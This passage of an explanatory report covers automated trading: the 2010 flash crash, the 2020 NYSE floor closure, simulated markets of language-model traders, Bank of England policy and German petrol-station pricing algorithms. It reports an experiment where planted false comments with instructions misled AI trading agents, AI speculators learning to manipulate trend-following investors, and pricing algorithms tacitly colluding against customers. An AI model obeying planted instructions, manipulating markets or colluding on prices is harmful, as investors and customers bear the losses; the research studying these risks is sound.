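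In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. At 9% of volume, that implies about 390,000 contracts changed hands in total. Yet the intermediaries, traders who buy and soon resell, never held more than about 6,000 between them. The final report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes fast traders passing contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds near the bottom of the fall, they traded over 27,000 contracts, almost half the volume in that time, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

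The final report also compares the sale with one of similar size that the same company had made within the previous year. The earlier sale combined manual orders with several programs that took account of price and time, and its first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The comparison covers only two days, with different market conditions, and a better selling rule might have slowed the 6 May sale without any manual orders.

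Kirilenko and colleagues asked whether fast traders behaved differently once prices collapsed. They identified intermediaries from trading in the three days before the crash, so an account's behaviour during the crash could not affect its category. They then separated high-frequency traders, who took part in far more of the trading, from slower market makers, and compared each group's holdings with prices second by second. The relationship between holdings and prices changed for the market makers when prices fell, but not for the high-frequency traders.

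The market could therefore fail without the fast traders doing anything unusual. Both groups bought some contracts as prices fell, but their combined holdings never exceeded 8% of what the fund company wanted to sell. Kirilenko and colleagues connect this with a theory that market makers keep too little capacity for a rare, very large sale because staying in the market all day is costly.

On the three ordinary days, the high-frequency traders also tended to buy the last contracts on offer just before the price rose. This fits another theory, that fast traders profit from prices that slower traders have not yet updated. A slower market maker, human or automated, loses money on such trades and so has a reason to offer fewer contracts.

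By 2:45:28 p.m., unfilled buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The program had been selling about 45 contracts a second on average, so it alone could have filled them all in 23 seconds.

### Pausing one market and slowing another

At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It is designed to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. One sale can push the price down to the next stop level, which sets off another sale. CME's system pauses trading when such a chain would move the E-mini's price outside a range of six index points, then a little over half a percent. During the pause traders can add, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new starting price.

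The E-mini stopped falling and by 3:08 was almost back to its earlier level. According to CME Group, share prices kept falling steeply after the futures had stopped, and the pause helped the recovery. CME had an interest in this account, but the timing makes it believable. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) says the same safeguard had stopped E-mini trading several times during the autumn 2008 financial crisis.

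A person can hardly work out what is happening in five seconds, so programs probably placed most of the new buy orders. If so, a simple automatic rule rescued this market, and human judgment contributed little beyond the design of the rule.

Shares did much worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and some securities traded at one penny. Many of the sellers were retail customers, including some who had placed stop orders to limit their losses. The exchanges later cancelled the trades that were at least 60% off, but they did not cancel sales at half price.

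Some of these sales were executed at stub quotes, which are offers to buy at a price so low that the market maker never expects to trade. Such offers technically fulfilled a market maker's duty to quote a price, so the duty did little for sellers once the serious offers had gone.

The NYSE had its own safeguard, the liquidity replenishment point. When a stock's price moved too sharply, the exchange switched from automatic trading to a slower, partly manual mode so that more buyers could come forward. Critics said this made the crash worse. Other exchanges were trading the same stocks at full speed, so orders bypassed the NYSE and went to places with fewer buyers. Defenders replied that the delay brought in buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The CFTC and SEC's preliminary report gave both views and left the matter open.

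Other figures in that report limit how much the slow mode can explain. About 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets and trade like shares. Nearly all of these funds have their main listing on NYSE Arca, a separate electronic exchange under the same owner. The slow mode on the New York Stock Exchange could have hurt them only indirectly, for instance by driving down the prices of the shares they held. Two other exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca because it was slow to respond, and some people blamed this for the shortage of buyers.

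The crash therefore doesn't clearly show whether the people on the NYSE floor helped. It is better evidence about how much of a market a pause has to cover. All E-mini trading takes place on one platform, so CME could stop every trader in the contract at once, whereas the NYSE could slow only its own part of the market. Within weeks the SEC was working with the exchanges on circuit breakers, which would pause trading in a single stock if its price moved too far. The pauses were meant to give both manual and automated buyers time to respond.

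### The floor closes in March 2020

The NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020 after two people at the exchange tested positive for COVID-19. Electronic trading continued, whereas all trading on the exchange had stopped when Hurricane Sandy and the attacks of 11 September 2001 emptied the floor. Floor brokers could no longer trade for their clients, but the designated market makers kept working from other locations.

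The closure removed one group of people from trading and cut another off from the conversations on the floor. People still placed many of the orders and oversaw the market makers' programs, so the exchange did not become fully automated.

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, measured what happened next. Their treated group consisted of stocks listed on the NYSE, which lost their floor traders. The control group consisted of similar stocks listed on Nasdaq, an exchange that has never had a floor. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

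Effect of the closure = (NYSE after − NYSE before) − (Nasdaq after − Nasdaq before)

Suppose the average spread rises from 10 to 16 cents on the NYSE and from 10 to 15 cents on Nasdaq. The method attributes one cent of the NYSE's increase to the closure and the other five to whatever affected both exchanges. This correction was essential in 2020, when average spreads rose 53% during the pandemic, according to *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020) by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association.

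With this correction, the spread on NYSE stocks rose by 11%, according to Money (2023). Pricing errors, which measure how far trading prices stray from a stock's estimated value, rose by 2% to 6%, according to University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). Both effects are small in dollar terms. A fund that buys $1 million of a stock with a spread of 0.1% pays about half the spread, or $500, and an 11% increase adds $55. Large funds trade far more than this, so the total can be substantial. Roesch told Money that the cost fell mainly on institutions and others who trade often or in large amounts. Fortune (2020) predicted that a typical individual investor would not notice the closure.

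An early draft of the study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, also found larger price swings within the day. When Brogaard and colleagues divided the day into half-hours, they found that the floor mattered most in the first and last, which include the auctions. They took this as a sign that people help most when the work is least routine. A program can easily match small orders at noon, but handling a large imbalance just before the close takes more judgment.

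Cboe, which runs an options exchange, had a similar experience. McCrank (2020), in *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, reports that some customers could not complete their riskiest and most complex orders after Cboe closed its trading floor. Cboe planned to reopen the floor, but also to introduce electronic tools that would do the same job. CME, which had done about 10% of its business on trading floors, saw little effect from closing them.

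### Two reopenings and the problem of the crisis

Comparing the NYSE with Nasdaq removes the effect of shocks that hit both exchanges equally, but not of shocks that hit NYSE companies harder. This is a concern because the floor closed just as share prices turned from a record fall to a recovery. Nasdaq lists many technology firms, while more of the companies on the NYSE had their supply chains disrupted. Matching similar stocks reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

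The reopening provides a second check, because a shock unrelated to the floor would be unlikely to reverse on the day the traders came back. The NYSE brought them back in two stages. About 80 floor brokers, a quarter of the usual number, returned on 26 May, and some of the designated market makers followed on 17 June.

The market makers had been trading all along, so their return changed where they worked more than what they could do. If the floor were useful only because brokers could place special orders for their clients, the first reopening should have restored most of its value. A further improvement after the second reopening would suggest that contact between brokers and market makers mattered. Brogaard and colleagues concluded from these two events that meeting in person helps people pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

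This is good evidence that the floor had some effect, but weaker evidence of why. Both reopenings were partial, and the traders who returned wore masks and worked between plexiglass barriers. According to SIFMA, just a quarter of the brokers still brought in 19% of closing-auction volume through their special orders on the first day back, compared with an average of 33% before the closure.

### The closing auction without its brokers

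*Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) uses the same closure to argue that floor brokers make the closing auction worse. Its argument concerns timing, since ordinary investors had to submit their auction orders by 3:50 p.m., while floor brokers could enter, change or cancel theirs until 3:59:50. Before the auction, the exchange publishes an indicative price, which estimates the closing price from the orders so far. This estimate left out the brokers' orders until 3:55, five minutes after everyone else's deadline.

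Investors therefore had to commit with poor information. In large American stocks between 2011 and 2018, the indicative price just before 3:55 differed from the final price by 0.1% on Nasdaq and by more than 1% on the NYSE. One in six NYSE auctions switched from too many buyers to too many sellers, or the reverse, either at 3:55 or in the last minute of trading.

When the floor closed, the brokers' late orders disappeared and most investors placed ordinary orders before the deadline. The share of the auction's final volume already matched by 3:55 rose from 56% to 84%, then fell back to 55% when the floor reopened. Early price estimates also improved by more than a percentage point, then worsened again.

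| Measure | Change on the NYSE, relative to Nasdaq, when the floor closed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | Up 11% | Brogaard and colleagues |
| Pricing errors | Up 2% to 6% | Brogaard and colleagues |
| Auction volume matched by 3:55 | Up 28 percentage points | Hu and Murphy |
| Gap between the 3:55 estimate and the closing price | Down by 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points | Hu and Murphy |
| Jump from the last trading prices to the closing price | Up about 0.04 percentage points | Hu and Murphy |

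These results are compatible. The clearest improvements Hu and Murphy found were in the information that investors receive before the auction, and much of that improvement was almost automatic, since an estimate gets better when the orders arrive earlier. But the closing price itself jumped further from the last trading prices while the floor was closed, which looks like a deterioration.

A bigger jump can be harmless if it reflects news. If a temporary rush of orders pushed the price away from its proper level, the price should return, so one test is how much of the jump reverses by the next morning. In the years before the pandemic, about two-thirds of the jump reversed on the NYSE, against about a third on Nasdaq, so the auction with floor brokers was less efficient. During the closure, the reversals on the NYSE became slightly weaker, but the change was not statistically significant.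 In a later version of the paper, Hu and Murphy nevertheless say the closure supports their view that the late orders cause the reversals. The effect of the closure on the final price is uncertain from the 2020 figures alone.

Hu and Murphy also suggest how the floor could help during the day and do harm at the close. Some firms on the floor have both brokers and designated market makers. Their privileged access to the closing auction may subsidize the narrow spreads they have to offer the rest of the day. If so, investors who trade at the close without a floor broker bear part of the cost of those spreads. The floor traders' advantage comes from the exchange's rules, whereas people in the commuting game gained from the agents' fixed habits.

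### What the people contributed

According to Roesch, floor traders help because they exchange information that electronic systems don't carry, and because clients can give a broker some freedom in deciding when and how to trade. Both advantages differ from the diversity of judgment that made three loan officers useful beside seven copies of one agent. A broker who hears that a large seller is about to appear has a fact that the programs lack, but a program might use that fact just as well if someone typed it in.

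Conversation can even make traders' mistakes more alike. Researchers would need to compare the errors of individual people and programs to find out whether this effect outweighs what traders learn from each other. Brogaard and colleagues used public records of trades and quotes, which do not show who made each decision.

The trading programs of 2020 are also a dated standard of comparison, because they could not call a broker to ask what was going on, while today's AI agents can hold a conversation. The 2020 closure cannot show whether floor traders would tell an AI agent what they tell a colleague.

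The NYSE has a financial interest in floor trading, so it is not a neutral source on its benefits. Hu and Murphy estimate that the higher fees on brokers' special orders brought the exchange an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018. During the closure, the NYSE published a study in which it reported that floor traders saved investors millions of dollars a day. According to the Congressional Research Service, the study compared the month before the closure, when prices were collapsing, with the first few weeks after it, when they were recovering. That difference in market conditions makes the study weak evidence of the floor's effect. Brogaard and colleagues work at universities, and their comparison with Nasdaq does not rely on the NYSE's analysis.

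Nasdaq, a rival exchange, has the opposite interest. In Markets Media, it argued that its fully electronic auction was better in stressed markets. As evidence, it reported that its advantage over the NYSE in closing-price stability had grown by 15% in the week the floor closed. But this figure also suggests that the NYSE's auction did relatively worse without its floor traders, which gives some support to the NYSE's case.

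Twelve of the 13 registered American stock exchanges work without floor traders. This shows that a market can run without a floor, but not that the floor is useless, because those twelve may benefit from prices that people on the NYSE helped to set. *Automated Versus Floor Trading* compared the automated Paris exchange with New York in the 1990s and found that trading cost 0.14% more in Paris, after allowing for differences between the stocks. This comparison is weaker than the one from 2020 because the two exchanges also differed in other ways.

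Spreads and pricing errors are also only a rough guide to safety. They measure the everyday cost of trading, whereas the flash crash was a rare event, and narrow spreads that morning did not prevent it in the afternoon. McCrank reports that the exchanges had no major technical failures after they went fully electronic, despite record volumes. That is mildly reassuring about automation, but the NYSE floor was completely closed for only nine weeks. If a market fails badly once every few years, it would probably get through nine weeks without a failure whether or not people were on the floor.

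## Simulated markets filled with AI traders

Some market failures happen only once every few years, which makes them hard to study in real markets. Researchers can instead simulate a market, fill it with AI traders and run it as often as they like. The traders can be language models, the technology behind today's AI agents. These simulations seldom include human traders, so they are better evidence about full automation than about mixed populations.

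### An asset with a known value

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a classic experiment in which human traders often produce bubbles. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% interest each period, and each share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14.

A share is worth 14 throughout, because 14 units of cash earn 0.70 in interest, which is also the average dividend. Paying 20 for a share makes sense only if another trader will pay more later.

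Henning and colleagues ran this market with six language models, filling each market with 20 copies of one model, and compared the results with 19 markets of people. They squared the gap between the price and the share's value of 14, then averaged it over time. The average human price had a squared error of about 430, which corresponds to a typical gap of 21. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a squared error of 0.5, or a typical gap of 0.7. The worst, GPT-3.5, had a typical gap of about 5.

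The human traders used more varied strategies than the AI agents and still produced much larger bubbles. This is good evidence for automation and counts against the idea that variety always protects a group. Varied strategies help little when rising prices tempt most traders to buy.

The task suits language models, though, because dividing 0.7 by 0.05 gives the right price, and the models may have read about the experiment in training. No such calculation gives the value of a real company's shares.

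Henning and colleagues also ran three markets with four copies of each of the six models. Prices stayed close to 14 in two of them, and the third had a bubble, though a smaller one than people usually produce. The squared error averaged 5.9, which was higher than for four of the six models when each traded only with copies of itself.

### Bubbles among AI traders

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) reports less reassuring results from almost the same market, run with 14 models. The agents' instructions stated that a share was always worth exactly 14, but on average prices rose above that value and later fell back, as they do in human bubbles. The agents expected recent price rises to continue despite those instructions. When the price was above 14, their written reasoning more often included plans to buy an overpriced share and resell it.

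| Traders | Squared error in Henning and colleagues | Squared error in Ouyang and Sui |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 27.6 |
| Most accurate model | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Least accurate model | 26.4 | 113.8 |
| People | 429.8 | not tested |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a bubble. Henning and colleagues asked whether AI bubbles are as large as human ones, while Ouyang and Sui asked whether they have the same shape, so both can be right. The least accurate model in Ouyang and Sui's study had about a quarter of the squared error of Henning and colleagues' human markets, although the two experiments differ too much for a close comparison.

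The choice of models explains some of the rest, since 12 of the 14 were new. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were in both studies, and their squared errors were about 35 times larger in the second, so something in the design must matter too. For example, Ouyang and Sui's market lasted 20 periods instead of 30, and they wrote their own prompts.

The wording of the agents' instructions is a plausible cause, because Ouyang and Sui could enlarge or shrink bubbles by changing it. Their figures, which appear to be average prices, rose from 17.0 to 22.3 when they told every agent to follow price trends, and fell from 17.0 to 15.4 when they told them to focus on the share's value. They suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions like the second. The result also means that one badly written instruction, copied to every agent, could destabilise a market.

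A model upgrade can have just as large an effect. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, had a squared error of 113.8, while the newer Llama 3.3 of the same size had 0.05. Mixing models did not reliably help. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o Mini together had a much smaller bubble than GPT-4o Mini alone, but some other pairs did about as badly as the worse of the two models did alone.

### How similarly different models trade

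Both experiments measured prices, which show whether traders were wrong together but not how much they had in common. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the similarity directly. They divided each agent's trade into two parts:

trade = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

The part with λ is corrective because it pushes the price toward the true value. Suppose a share is worth 120 and trades at 100. An agent that usually buys 1.25 shares for each unit of mispricing would buy 25. If it buys 30, the other five are the remainder, which Ross and colleagues call non-corrective. The remainder can include a sensible reaction to news, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. Its effect on the market depends on whether different agents' remainders cancel out.

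Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading situations, which varied in the gap between price and value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each situation, removed the corrective part and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, with capability measured by general tests unrelated to finance. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained about half of the variation in similarity between pairs. Sharing a company had no significant effect by itself. Ross and colleagues estimate that averaging over such models, however many there were, would remove only about half of the remainder's variance. Given this shared-error floor, averaging over a crowd of them would reduce the variance about as much as averaging over two independent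 traders.

That estimate is rough. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical tests look more conclusive than they are. Averaging five answers also removes some of each model's randomness, which makes the models look more alike than they would in single trades. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that more accurate models tend to make the same errors on test questions.

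### More AI traders, with true and false information

Correlation between AI agents is harmless, or even useful, if the agents are right. Ross and colleagues showed this in a simulated market for one share, whose true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The traders were copies of one language model and "noise traders", simple programs that buy and sell random amounts. Each AI agent received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the share's value.

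The average pricing error fell steadily as the AI share rose from zero to 100%, with each of the three models tested. In the fully automated markets, the error was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three, but it traded least in response to a given mispricing, so prices took longer to adjust.

Noise traders ignore the price, the estimate of the share's value and their own losses, so they do not represent people. Almost any trader who could read the estimate would improve a market full of them. The falling error therefore does not show that AI agents price shares better than people do.

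Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to what every agent read in each round. In one version the comments were ordinary and mixed, and every order the agents placed pushed the price in the right direction. In the hostile version, all eight comments falsely claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. An agent that believes this values a share worth 120 at about 92 to 96, so it sells at 100 when it should buy.

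With the false comments, more AI traders made prices worse. In the fully automated markets, the pricing error reached five to seven times the level in a market of noise traders alone. Only 68% of Gemini's orders and 54% of Haiku's still pushed the price in the right direction. Sonnet, the most capable model, did worse than chance, at 42%.

An attacker may therefore only need to plant the same false story where all the agents will read it, without breaking into any trading system. The test was severe, because the comments were unanimous, appeared in every round and included an instruction. Real news is usually more mixed, and a firm could teach its agents to distrust instructions in the news.

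The noise traders were unaffected by the false stories only because they could not read them. People can read false stories and believe them, so this experiment cannot show whether keeping human traders would have limited the damage. That would probably depend on whether they could check the stories another way, such as by calling the company, and did so before selling. Traders who relied on the same feed as the agents would add little protection.

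### Automatic selling across millions of accounts

The usual response to correlated agents is to spread them across models from more companies. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tests this response in a simulation of investment apps, where an AI agent manages each client's savings. The agents are simple rule-based programs, not language models. The simulation uses 33 years of share price data, real market shares for AI companies and measured correlations between models.

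Kohli first calculated how many independent decision-makers a very large number of such agents are worth:

effective number = 1 / {(1−h) × [ρ + (1−ρ)H]}

Here h is the share of an agent's view that comes from the individual client, and Kohli sets it at 0.4. Of the rest, a share ρ = 0.48 is common to all AI companies' models, a figure from Ross and colleagues. H is the probability that two randomly chosen clients use the same company's model. One company had 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. The effective number is then 1/(0.6 × 0.82), or about 2.0. If clients were spread over a huge number of companies, H would approach zero, but the effective number would rise only to 3.5.

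The uniform population in Kohli's simulation did sell together, but not because its agents held similar opinions. Most opinions are about which shares to hold, so if a million agents decide that banks will do better than airlines, they sell airlines and buy banks. Prices of individual shares may move too far, but little money leaves the market.

Money leaves the market when automatic risk rules make agents reduce all their holdings. Half of Kohli's agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% sell half their holdings after losing 15%. The agents calculate volatility the same way from the same prices, so they tend to sell on the same day. Their sales push prices down and set off more sales, much like the chains of stop orders that the safeguard interrupted during the flash crash.

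Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed down the market in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was at least 0.62% when the agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5%, and 2.16% when they held 15%. Spreading the clients over more AI companies had no measurable effect on the fall, but changing how the agents sold had a large effect.

| Change to the system | Effect on the worst falls caused by agents |
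| --- | --- |
| Ten AI companies of equal size | 0% (±5 points) |
| Random noise added to each agent's opinions | 0% to +12% |
| Sales spread over five days | −24% |
| Limit on agents' total trading in a stressed market | −35% |
| Different thresholds and settings for different agents' risk rules | −52% |
| Slower sales, trading limit and varied rules together | −63% |

The combined package had no measurable cost to clients, but random noise was expensive. At the highest noise level, agents replaced their whole portfolio about eleven times a year instead of once, and clients lost the equivalent of 2.3% a year. Random numbers helped in the experiment with two servers because they sent agents to different places, but here the noise only created extra trades. The risk rules still made the agents sell together.

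### Which kind of diversity helps

Kohli's result implies that a remedy has to diversify when and how fast agents sell. Ten agents with different opinions are still a monoculture in a crisis if they share a rule for when to sell. A regulator that measured diversity by counting AI companies would miss this. Agents that all run on one model can be fairly safe together if they sell at different thresholds and speeds.

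Having more companies helps if the fault lies in one company's model. When Kohli fed false pessimistic information to the agents of a company with 80% of clients, share prices fell by up to 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the company had only 10% of clients. But when the false information reached every company's agents, prices fell about as much under today's market shares (1.22%) as with ten equal companies (1.28%). Kohli's package of slower sales, varied rules and a trading limit roughly halved the 1.22% fall, to 0.64%.

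In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents holding 10% of the market made the largest fall in share prices 8.6 percentage points deeper. The package reduced the extra fall to 2.5 points. In the slower crisis of 2008, the agents made the final fall 1.5 points smaller, because they sold early and bought again before prices reached the bottom. Automatic selling seems most dangerous when prices fall quickly.

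People might provide some of this protection without trying, since they react at different times and seldom follow exact formulas. Kohli compared the AI agents with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month, on different days. The AI agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by the older advisers. A human adviser who sees clients on different days would spread out sales in a similar way, but so would a program with a built-in delay. The result therefore supports staggering decisions more than it supports having humans make them.

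Clients who stay closely involved may even help to synchronise the agents. Kohli's model assumes that clients open their apps more often after large price movements, and each conversation can lead to trades.

These results depend on the simulation's assumptions. Kohli represents all other investors by a formula for how far prices move when agents trade, so no one buys cheap shares, which would reduce the falls, or sells ahead of the agents, which would deepen them. Real language models might also form opinions about the market as a whole more often than Kohli's agents do. If they all predicted a crash, those predictions alone could cause one, and the number of companies would matter only if the models disagreed.

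### Trend followers as targets

Kohli's agents harm others by accident, but agents that seek profit may also learn to exploit particular investors. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations of this by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji. The AI speculators in these simulations learn by trial and error. Each keeps a table of the expected profit from every action in every situation and updates it after each trade.

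The other investors in the simulation include trend followers, who buy after prices have risen and sell after they have fallen. When good news arrives, the speculators buy more than the news justifies, which pushes the price too high and prompts the trend followers to buy. The speculators then sell to them at a profit, and the trend followers lose money when the price falls back to the share's true value. The same method works in reverse after bad news.

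The speculators never communicate, and nobody programs them to cooperate. Their cooperation is surprising because the plan has two weak points, which *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains. Once a large bubble exists, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others do. And if one speculator spoils the plan before a large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it. The speculators overcame both problems by learning to change their behaviour when the price crossed certain levels.

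The speculators produced bubbles only when they could plan ahead and trend following was strong. Agents that only reacted to past results did not produce the same pattern, and if there are few trend followers, nobody buys the inflated shares.

AI speculators in this market profit because the trend followers keep chasing prices, much as people in the commuting game profited because the agents kept avoiding one road. Both results suggest that participants who fail to adapt lose, whether they are people or programs. The trend followers here follow a fixed rule and never learn from their losses. Real investors might learn, but they would find it harder than the commuters did, because share prices move for many reasons and investors can rarely tell which one caused a loss.

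Even if AI agents replaced every human investor, better planners could still find trend followers to exploit. Ouyang and Sui's language models also expected price rises to continue, and Kohli cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which language models extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as people did. If such agents were exploited, the clients whose savings they manage would bear the losses.

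Goldstein seems too optimistic in arguing that, because an AI agent does not know whether it is in a laboratory, experiments on agents carry over to real markets more easily than experiments on people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o behaved very differently in two versions of nearly the same market, and a real market differs from a simulation much more than those versions differed from each other. The work on speculators shows that agents can coordinate to manipulate prices without communicating, but gives little idea of how common this will be.

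Goldstein expects people to remain in financial markets because, much like the brokers on the NYSE floor, they have information that algorithms lack. How well they would do against AI traders is still an open question. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) studies this question with human traders who, unlike the trend followers, can anticipate how the AI will behave.

### The Bank of England's response

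The Bank of England, which oversees the stability of Britain's financial system, treats AI trading more as a future risk than a present one. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. Hall named herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once, as one danger to watch, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

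Members of parliament accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what would happen. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter published in April 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations and working with other countries to learn how AI agents might affect trading. Its tests would focus on herding that could deepen market falls.

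Breeden returned to the subject in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at a European Central Bank conference in June that called on central banks to adapt quickly and cooperate across borders. Breeden warned that AI could make markets more volatile in a crisis, and that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents. Breeden also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

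The speed of trading in the flash crash supports that judgment. A supervisor can still watch the whole market, but needs the right measure. In Kohli's simulation, ordinary volatility was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when agents held 15% of the market, so a supervisor watching volatility would have seen almost no change. A measure based on the agents' combined trading predicted more than half of the variation in later worst-case falls, while the concentration of AI companies predicted none of it. Kohli tested these measures only on simulated markets.

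The Bank is also studying "kill switches" for AI trading agents, according to OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A kill switch is riskier than a trading pause like the one in the flash crash, which let new buy orders arrive. Switching off the agents would stop their selling but also remove any that were ready to buy, and clients would have to manage their own savings during a crisis.

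Limiting the agents' total trading is a milder option, and it works better if the agents are already less synchronised. In Kohli's simulation, the limit restricted trading on 14.6% of days when it was the only safeguard, but on 0.7% of days when the agents also sold more slowly and had varied risk rules.

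## Petrol stations in Germany that adopted pricing algorithms

The AI speculators that profited from trend-following investors learned to cooperate without exchanging messages. Sellers can coordinate their prices in the same way, which harms their customers. Germany's petrol stations offer a rare test outside the laboratory, because after 2017 some pairs of neighbouring stations both used software to set prices, some both had people set them, and some had one of each.

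### How prices stay high without an agreement

Tacit collusion occurs when sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to punish a price cut. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, used a pricing game simple enough to work through by hand. Sixty customers each buy one unit per round from the cheapest seller if the price is 4 or less. The sellers have no costs, choose whole-number prices and share the customers equally if they tie.

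If two sellers both charge 4, each earns 30 × 4 = 120 per round. A seller who drops to 3 wins all 60 customers and earns 60 × 3 = 180. Suppose the rival then charges 1 for one round, the first seller does the same, and both go back to 4.

| Seller's choice | First round | Second round | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep charging 4 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Cut to 3, then face punishment | 180 | 30 | 210 |

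The price cut costs the seller 30, so a seller who expects this response keeps the price at 4. Customers pay 240 in total per round, instead of the 60 they would pay at a price of 1.

This only works if the rival reacts quickly. If the rival takes two rounds to notice a price cut, the first seller earns 180 twice before the round of punishment. That makes 390 over three rounds, compared with 360 for keeping the price high, so cutting is more profitable. More sellers also make collusion harder. Three sellers earn 80 each at a price of 4, but a cut still brings 180 and a round of punishment leaves 20. A seller who cuts therefore earns 200 over two rounds, compared with 160 for keeping the price high, so one round of punishment no longer deters anyone, though two rounds would.

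German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time since August 2013, so that drivers can find cheap petrol on their phones. Pricing software can use the same data to detect a competitor's price cut and react within minutes. By early 2024, the German cartel office counted about 18 price changes a day, up from four or five a decade earlier, according to PYMNTS.

### Finding the stations that adopted

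In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the software affected margins, the gap between a station's retail price and the wholesale price. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary with the same title. Vendors told customers that their programs learn from past sales, costs and rivals' prices, and that a large majority of users let them run without human intervention. If the vendors are right, a station with such a program is an automated participant.

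No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. They used four markers: the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to rivals, and the responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, they found the week with the sharpest break. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

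Stations also chose whether to adopt, so simply comparing adopters with non-adopters would be misleading. An ambitious manager might buy the software and also raise margins in other ways. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but should affect margins in no other way. Their instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted. A head office can encourage adoption by subsidising software or training staff, and that decision doesn't depend on any one station's manager or street.

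The method fails if brands that promoted the software changed their pricing in other ways at the same time. As a check, the researchers used local broadband quality instead, since most of these programs run in the cloud. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

### Margins with no adopter, one or two

Assad, Clark and colleagues (draft, January 2021) compared postcodes with exactly two stations. Postcodes where only one station had adopted a pricing algorithm are the mixed population.

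| Adopters | Who set the prices | Change in average margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither station | Two people | Baseline |
| One station | A person and an algorithm | None |
| Both stations | Two algorithms | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

In markets with two stations, average prices rose by 4 cents per litre when both adopted the software, which adds €2 to a 50-litre fill. Margins did not change significantly when stations with no competitor in their postcode adopted it. This is strong evidence that the software affected competition, because a program that only predicted demand better should have raised margins at those stations too.

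The size of the increase in margins is less certain than the pattern. An earlier version by Assad estimated it at 28%, Clark and Ershov's summary gave almost 40% for markets with two or three stations, and a notice from MSI (2024) for a webinar by Ershov gave 30%. The published article still finds that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts an algorithm.

According to the 2021 draft, margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The delay is consistent with algorithms slowly learning what happens when they cut prices, and a regulator who checked after six months would have found no increase in margins. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase, and the more expensive station undercut the cheaper one less often. In the two-seller game, immediate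 matching means that a seller that cuts its price never earns the 180.

### Doubts about the German data

Some of the stations classed as adopters may have changed their pricing for other reasons. Random misclassification usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, but misclassification could create a false effect if it tends to happen where competition is already weakening. The 2021 draft used three markers instead of four and classed about 30% of stations as adopters. The main result held under both methods, which is somewhat reassuring.

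Nobody knows which program each station used. Harrington (2024) reports that software from one vendor, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. Two stations that share a vendor might have high prices because the vendor's program handles both the same way or pools their data, rather than because two separate programs learned to collude. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software for this reason.

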